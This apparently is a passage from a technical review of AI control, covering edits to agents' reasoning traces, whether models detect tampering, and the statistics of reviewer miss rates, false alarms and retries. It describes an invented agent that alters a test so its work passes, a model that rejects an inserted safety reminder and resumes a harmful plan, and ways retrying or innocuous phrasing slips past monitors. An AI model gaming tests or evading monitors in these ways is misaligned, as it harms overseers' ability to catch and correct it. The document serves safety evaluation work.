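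Paraphrasing the whole trace so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed many of the hesitations, and only 6.8% of the sentences before the cut expressed doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of the sentences after the cut. A reviewer should therefore change as little of the existing trace as possible. Tidying the agent's wording could remove the hesitations that lead it to check its work and catch mistakes, including any in the reviewer's own sentence.

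Recovery also takes extra tokens, even when the final answer is right. The table gives the change in trace length relative to the original, not counting the inserted text:

| Change to the trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct step from another model | −0.3% | +1.1% | +8.0% |
| False step | +8.8% | +10.4% | +16.4% |
| False mathematical fact | +15.0% | +14.8% | +17.7% |
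| Start of unrelated reasoning | +21.4% | +22.0% | +34.8% |
| Random characters | +33.8% | +6.2% | +6.2% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +124.1% | +53.8% | +167.2% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −59.7% | −61.8% | −43.6% |

Most models reasoned only a little longer after a correct and relevant sentence, but much longer after text that didn't belong. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was an exception, with traces about five times as long even after a correct step. Traces were shorter after paraphrasing, but accuracy also fell.

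Adding "Wait" after the change helped most when the inserted text was unrelated to the problem. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points when unrelated reasoning was inserted 10% of the way through the trace, but by only about one point when the inserted steps were false. Adding "Wait" after a safety edit might do harm, because it could lead the agent to reconsider the reviewer's sentence.

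A weaker reviewer's text may do little damage to a strong model's work. In another test, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue from another's changed trace. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, compared with 99.3% from its own. The small model was robust on only 67.1% from QwQ-32B's traces, compared with 65.3% from its own. The continuing model's ability seems to matter much more than the quality of the trace.

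In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered partial solutions to school mathematics problems and had 13 models finish them. The models included closed ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A false calculation lowered small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, but larger models' accuracy fell much less. Correct unit conversions, such as minutes to seconds, still lowered medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. Superfluous steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%. The partial solutions came from a dataset, so the results are evidence of how models handle a supplied draft, not their own hidden reasoning.

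### Whether models notice

A model that recognises an edit might ignore it. It might also learn what the reviewer objects to and leave that out of later traces. Or it might conclude that it is being tested and behave well only during tests.

In June 2026, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this with four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used six kinds of change:

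- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole trace
- replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem

In the detection tests, researchers changed half the traces, told the model that its reasoning might have been altered, and asked whether it had been. The models mostly scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, often by too little to rule out chance. They did better when the change was an irrelevant insertion. Many failed to detect the change even when half their reasoning was missing. Without the warning, accuracy stayed at chance level.

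Locating the change was even harder. Even when told what kind of change to look for, the models located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases. They located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. But when the inserted step was on topic and didn't follow from the previous one, their accuracy at detecting a change fell well below chance.

The models also detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting abnormal reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of how they themselves reason.

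This is reassuring for truncation, which adds no outside text, but less so for safety edits, because the sentence a reviewer inserts usually contradicts what the model was planning. Napa and colleagues build on informal experiments from 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, in which the models noticed changes more often when the changes affected a decision or conflicted with the user's instructions.

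One of those experiments resembles a safety edit. The prompt told the model to act as a harmful medical assistant and to point out any tampering with its thoughts. Halfway through the trace, the researchers inserted a reminder to give accurate and ethical advice. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out tampering in 38% of the edited runs and 2% of the unedited ones. The share of harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%. In one trace, the model rejected the inserted thought as not its own and returned to its harmful plan.

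The prompt had told the model to play a harmful role and to look for tampering, so this doesn't show that a model with a bad plan of its own would do the same. Most runs also stayed harmful without any mention of tampering, so the edit would have failed in most cases even if the model had never noticed it.

### Reactions that the text does not show

A model may react to a change without mentioning it. Cetoli tested this on answers instead of reasoning traces in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (August 2026). While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" it wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models, and three of those models classified the replies by majority vote.

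Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of the replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word. Between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that someone had substituted a word. Models that commented on the word usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo in the user's question or a joke of their own.

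Every model's predictions shifted, though. Cetoli measured surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token it wrote. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a substitution was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer, so a typical token was about 6% to 42% less probable. The model with the largest shift, gpt-oss-20B, commented on the odd word in only 13% of replies, so a lack of comment is a poor indicator of how much an edit has shifted a model's predictions.

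G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related difference in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models had three to four times lower entropy on their own output than on text from elsewhere. Their advantage on their own answers over other models' answers was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

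The models could also report when someone else had written the start of their response, but through a different internal mechanism. Asking a model about an edit therefore tests only one of the ways it might recognise text it didn't write. A model should be much less likely to recognise a resampled step as foreign, because it wrote the step itself, though G. and Lindsey studied ordinary responses rather than reasoning traces.

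### What is known about closed models

Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would be best at detecting changes, but they could not edit those models' traces from outside. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing so in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They had closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 write their reasoning in a visible block at the start of the response, where the researchers could supply the first sentences.

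The researchers asked the model harmless questions of taste, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those it always answered the same way. They then started its reasoning with text that favoured the other option, checked whether it returned to its usual answer, and asked it whether anyone had tampered with its text.

Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of these runs and reported tampering in about 35%. It never reported tampering when there was none. The researchers combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of changed texts that the model flags and the share of unchanged texts that it passes:

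$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.352 + 1) = 0.676,$$

or 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers questioned it in more revealing ways, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the changes.

Noticing and reverting were largely separate. In 25% of the runs, Opus 4.5 reverted but did not report tampering, and in 11% it reported tampering but followed the inserted reasoning anyway. The two responses also depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 would report it rose almost fivefold, but the rewording had no clear effect on reverting. The odds of reverting rose 32-fold when the insertion argued against Opus 4.5's usual preference instead of for it.

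A reviewer who imitates the agent's style may therefore make an edit harder to notice without making it last. This seems to conflict with *Thought Branches*, where sentences the model could have written changed behaviour more than sentences from elsewhere. But those sentences also addressed the specific idea before them, while Wang and colleagues changed only the wording. How well an edit fits the argument may matter more than whether it sounds like the model.

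The models rarely mentioned the changes without being asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier responses in ordinary conversations and simply asked 14 models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacements. Some apparent detection came from accidental clues. In one set of coding and agent tests, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding runs, so a model's denial that it wrote something is weak evidence that someone else did.

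None of these studies edited the hidden reasoning of a closed frontier model, where a developer would use the method. Claude Opus 4.5 is also well behind the current models. Developers of closed models can run such tests themselves.

### Testing a model before relying on edits

The developer of the invoicing agent could collect traces that contain a plan like $s_4$, cut each trace just before the plan, and compare the model's continuations after inserting nothing, a neutral sentence, or $s_4'$. Each run has to continue to the final action.

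Suppose the agent changes the test in 60 of 100 runs with nothing inserted and in 58 with a neutral sentence inserted. With $s_4'$ inserted, it starts work on the rounding in 90 runs but still changes the test in 35. It never started on the rounding in at most 10 of those 35, so in at least 25 it followed the edit at first but later changed the test anyway. A developer who read only the next few steps would put the edit's success rate at 90%.

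To test whether the agent notices edits, the developer can copy finished runs, half of them unedited, and ask about tampering only in the copies. This keeps the question out of the agent's working trace, which matters because Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance made them report and resist changes more often, and also led to more false reports of tampering. The program should also save edited text in exactly the same format as the agent's own, without stray tags or unusual spacing that would reveal the edit.

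## Measuring the safety gained and the usefulness lost

An edit that keeps the invoicing agent away from the test file may still not be worth making, for example if the agent then fixes half as many bugs or a person has to read every trace. To judge an intervention, the developer runs the same tasks with and without it and compares five figures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Remaining rate of bad results | Bad results that get through, divided by all tasks |
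| Usefulness | Task score with the intervention, divided by the score of the model left alone |
| Extra computation | Tokens that both models process, compared with an untouched run |
| Delay | Added time before the agent acts |
| Reviewer time | Minutes of human reading per 100 tasks |

The scoring needs a check that the agent can't satisfy by misbehaving. The agent could pass a test by changing it, so the developer would compare the invoice totals with correct ones. A task that the reviewer stops should score zero. Otherwise, a reviewer that stopped every difficult task would appear not to reduce usefulness.

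False alarms don't always reduce usefulness much. In the REACT study, Zhang and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it triggered on at most 5% of harmless requests in a development set. It then triggered on 4.7% of everyday instructions, but the answers' average usefulness score fell only from 92.0 to 91.9 out of 100. When they edited every request, the score fell to 87.4. If each false alarm had stopped an agent instead, the developer would have lost nearly 5% of the harmless tasks.

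The developer has to measure the extra computation on the model in use, because it varies widely between models. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, unrelated Wikipedia text lengthened one model's reasoning traces by 53% and another's by 665%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) measures delay as the share of a trace that the model has already written when the monitor correctly raises an alarm. The average covers only the bad traces that the monitor catches, so a monitor that catches just the obvious ones can look fast. The delay figure is therefore only informative alongside the miss rate.

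### What to compare the intervention with

A model with no intervention is the easiest baseline to beat, so a useful evaluation also compares editing with a better prompt and with stopping the run at the first flag. A better prompt takes almost no extra computation and needs no access to the trace. Stopping uses the same reviewer as editing and needs no replacement text. If stopping lets through as few bad results as editing, the only advantage of editing is the work the agent goes on to finish.

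Reviewing only the final answer or action is often the hardest baseline to beat. In the invoicing case, a reviewer can spot the altered test from a list of changed files, without reading $s_4$. Control experiments have found this kind of review effective, so to improve on it, reading the trace has to catch more problems or catch them sooner.

With plain answers, checking the reasoning as well can catch much more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and found that reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an influence, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Of these solutions, 24 reached the right answer through reasoning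 that contained an error, so checking only the final answer would pass them all.

In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues gave eight monitoring models the correct answer, and average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. But the monitors got no better at finding errors in traces with right answers. They were largely checking whether the trace's conclusion matched the answer they had been given. A developer who tests a reviewer with information it won't have during live runs will underestimate its miss rate.

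Ghosal and colleagues compared SafeThink with several simpler methods. The times below are averages over five models:

| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on MathVista | Seconds per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model left alone | 44.0% | 63.5% | 7.6 |
| No reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% | 4.6 |
| Shortened reasoning | 31.8% | 53.0% | 5.2 |
| Fixed safety sentence at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% | 7.3 |
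| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% | 7.9 |

Suppressing or shortening the reasoning saved time but lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. The table omits a filter on the finished answer, so it doesn't show how much of SafeThink's gain required intervening in the reasoning.

Small samples can also miss rare failures. If the developer sees no bad results in $n$ independent runs, the true rate $r$ could still be about $3/n$, because the chance of seeing none, $(1-r)^n$, is about 5% at that rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 independent runs with no bad results. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because they share its difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues therefore calculated error margins by resampling whole questions, together with all their traces.

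### The remaining risk when every task is alike

Here is an invented example. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, and the reviewer accepts it or has the model draw again. On every task, a share $b = 2\%$ of draws is bad. The reviewer's miss rate is $m = 10\%$ and its false-alarm rate is $f = 5\%$. A single draw can end in four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
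| Bad draw | $bm = 0.2\%$ | $b(1-m) = 1.8\%$ |
| Harmless draw | $(1-b)(1-f) = 93.1\%$ | $(1-b)f = 4.9\%$ |

The reviewer accepts a draw with probability $A = bm + (1-b)(1-f) = 0.933$. The program reaches the $k$-th draw only if the reviewer has rejected all the earlier ones, which happens with probability $(1-A)^{k-1}$. Adding up the chances of accepting a bad draw over at most $N$ tries gives the remaining rate of bad results:

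$$B_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-A)^{k-1}\,bm = \frac{bm}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^N\right].$$

As the number of tries grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 and the rate approaches $0.002/0.933$, or about 0.21%. The average number of draws approaches $1/A \approx 1.07$, about 7% more than without a reviewer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for the chance of accepting a correct answer.

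Stopping after one rejection would let through 0.20%, so redrawing adds no safety here. Its benefit is finishing the 6.7% of tasks that stopping would abandon.

The miss rate in this formula has to include bad results that leave no sign in the trace. If the trace shows the problem in 80% of bad draws and the reviewer catches 90% of those, $m$ is 28%, and the remaining rate is about 0.6%.

### The remaining risk when some tasks always go wrong

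Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 98% of tasks never produce a bad draw and 2% always do. The 2% might be bugs that the agent can't fix, so it changes the test every time. The first draw is still bad 2% of the time, and a developer who drew only once per task could not tell this case from the previous example.

On one of the always-bad tasks, a bad result gets through unless the reviewer rejects every draw. The chance that it gets through within $N$ tries is

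$$1-(1-m)^N = 1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

for ten tries. About 65% of these tasks therefore end badly, or 1.3% of all tasks, which is six times the rate in the previous example. Ten tries have undone most of the reviewer's work.

This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes on different draws are independent. If the model wrote the same text every time and the reviewer always gave the same verdict, the rate would stay at 0.2% despite retries. But the wording usually changes, and each new wording is another chance to get past the reviewer.

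Most real tasks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. With the same reviewer and no limit on tries, the risk on a single task depends heavily on how often the model produces a bad draw there:

| Bad draws on the task | Bad results among accepted draws |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses a similar formula for selecting training examples and warns that large numbers of samples amplify rare false passes.

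Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 128 problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would produce a right answer to 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Ghosal and colleagues found something similar with attacks on three models. They had each model write up to 20 candidates for its next reasoning step, without inserting a safety phrase, and kept the one with the highest safety score. That score stayed below their threshold even with 20 candidates. In that situation, a strict reviewer rejects every candidate, and a reviewer that makes occasional mistakes eventually accepts an unsafe one.

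### Retrying selects for the reviewer's mistakes

A program that retries until the reviewer approves the result selects harmless work, but also bad work that the reviewer mistakes for harmless. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models wrote solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then checked that solution with a more thorough set.

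The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard tasks, where false passes were more likely. The share rose much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for this.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. With larger penalties, the best limit was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model for the task.

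Best-of-$n$ sampling, where the program draws $n$ candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a related problem. Every score contains some error, so the top candidate among many is likely to be one the reviewer has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

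*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this gap by comparing the score being optimised with a second, "gold" score that stood in for true quality. Larger models performed better overall, but the gap between their two scores was about as wide as it was for smaller models. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of standard best-of-$n$ sampling on school mathematics rose and then fell as $n$ grew.

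This decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly. The decline depends on whether the errors favour the candidates that selection picks. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can also improve throughout or fall from the start. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds best-of-$n$ optimal by one measure if $n$ is well tuned, and proposes sampling from all candidates above a threshold to avoid the decline.

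A safety reviewer could likewise accept the first draw that passes. Allowing more tries then doesn't make an accepted draw on a given task any more likely to be bad. But on tasks where every draw is bad, more tries make it more likely that the reviewer accepts one.

Asking more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar had verdicts from eight language models on answers to mathematics problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

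The miss rate can also rise when the developer replaces the untrusted model with a better one. Iyengar found that the same basic programming tests passed 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A miss rate measured on last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's. Stroebl and colleagues found that a *passing* solution was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Both findings can be true because weak models write many more wrong solutions.

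### False alarms over a long trace

So far the reviewer has judged each attempt once. If it judges every step, even rare false alarms accumulate. Suppose a harmless trace has $T$ steps and the reviewer wrongly flags each with probability $f$, independently of the others. The whole trace escapes only if every step does, so the share of harmless traces with at least one interruption is

$$F = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

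A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would interrupt $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of harmless 200-step traces. At a rate of 0.05%, it would interrupt $1-0.9995^{200}$, or about 10%.

The difference matters most when people handle the alarms. In Levy and colleagues' study, the median time per question was 44 seconds. If each interruption took that long, a person would spend about 10.6 hours handling alarms from 1,000 harmless traces at the higher rate and 1.2 hours at the lower one.

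If each flag removes one step and the program allows three retries per run, then at the higher rate about 15% of harmless traces would receive a fourth flag and go to the fallback.

False alarms tend to cluster in particular traces, so the share of interrupted traces may be lower than the formula gives. It can't exceed $Tf$, no matter how the alarms are related. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generation, uses this bound to limit the false alarm rate at each step. If the developer can tolerate interruptions in 10% of harmless traces, the limit is $10\%/200 = 0.05\%$ per step.

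### Setting the threshold

A limit for each step is hard to calibrate, because estimating a rate of one in 2,000 takes thousands of traces. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set the threshold on whole traces instead. For the invoicing agent, this would work as follows:

1. Collect complete traces from runs that ended well.
2. Have the reviewer score every step, and keep only the most alarming score from each trace.
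3. Set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it.
4. Measure the miss rate at that threshold on separate traces that ended badly.

The number of harmless traces needed depends on the guarantee. To be at least $1-\delta$ confident that the program will interrupt no more than a share $\alpha$ of harmless traces, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 10% limit and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), that is 29 traces. With so few, the threshold has to be set at the most alarming score among them, which will miss many bad traces. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred traces were enough for good results. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a looser rule that keeps the rate below the limit on average. With 100 harmless traces and a 10% limit, this rule allows a threshold that flags up to nine of them.

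Treating scores as probabilities can produce more false alarms than intended. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 40%, but using the reviewer's raw scores as probabilities gave 60%. Calibrating the threshold on the most alarming score lowered the rate to 12%, but the monitor then caught only 36% of failing runs. Their full method, which also learns how the sequence of scores differs between successful and failing runs, caught 78% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 31%.

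Schirmer and colleagues found that simple thresholds did about as well as that method and raised correct alarms earlier. The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of method. At a false-alarm rate near 30% on mathematics problems, monitors using a separate reviewer's scores caught over 90% of wrong solutions, compared with about 50% for monitors using only the solving model's own token probabilities. The reviewer adds computation to every run because it has to process every step.

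These guarantees hold only if future traces resemble the calibration traces, so the developer has to repeat the calibration for each new model or kind of task. They also cover only false alarms. A model that learns to phrase its plans more innocently could raise the miss rate without affecting the false-alarm rate.

### Setting the retry limit and the fallback

The best retry limit depends on how the bad draws are distributed across tasks, so the developer needs several labeled draws from each task in a sample. Iyengar's method uses such a sample to choose the number of tries and, in some settings, the threshold. Across the settings tested, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Assuming that errors were independent led to worse choices, raising the average loss on MATH from 0.54 to 1.69 points.

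For the invented tasks of which 2% always go wrong, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tries allowed | Bad results, as a share of all tasks | Harmless tasks sent to the fallback, as a share of all tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.20% | 4.90% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.30% | almost none |

The second try lowers the share of harmless tasks sent to the fallback by 4.66 percentage points and raises the share of bad results by 0.18 points. If the fallback achieves nothing, the second try is worthwhile as long as one bad result does less harm than losing about 26 finished tasks. The third try is worthwhile only if a bad result does less harm than losing 1.4 finished tasks, so few developers would want it. If a bad result is worse than losing about 465 finished tasks, even one try does more harm than good.

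A useful fallback lowers these limits. If the trusted model can do the tasks 60% as well as the untrusted one, sending a harmless task to it loses only 40% of the task's value. The second try is then worthwhile only if a bad result does less harm than losing about 10 finished tasks.

The threshold and the retry limit should be set together. Iyengar found that when a coding agent had one attempt at each problem, a strict check reduced the share it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check also rejected correct work. The planner selected no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more. A safety reviewer can't drop the check when the model has only one attempt, but a stricter threshold loses less work if the model can try again.

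Repeated rejection also helps identify always-bad tasks. With the invented figures, these make up 27% of the tasks that fail one review and 87% of those that fail two. The program could therefore block the action after two rejections and pass the task to a person, who would see about 19 of every 1,000 tasks.

### What published trace studies report

Studies of trace editing usually report how often harmful outputs got through and how accurate the model remained on ordinary problems. Some also report how often the model refused harmless requests, response times, token counts or the number of classifier calls. These figures are enough to compare methods for getting a model to refuse a harmful request.

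The published results are much less useful for the invoicing agent. Xiong, Liu and colleagues report accuracy and token counts for their trained gate, but they tested it on contest problems, where the only bad result is a wrong answer. The 2026 comparison of editing methods included blackmail and reward hacking, but didn't measure how the edits affected ordinary work. Neither study reports the miss rate or whole-trace false-alarm rate for a weaker reviewer looking for bad plans in an agent's reasoning. They also don't measure human reviewing time or compare these methods with reviewing only the action.

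The most important missing measurement is how bad draws are spread across tasks. The two invented examples with a 2% rate differ only in this spread, so the average over all prompts that safety studies usually report can't distinguish them. A developer could measure the spread by drawing 20 times from each of several hundred tasks and counting the bad draws per task.
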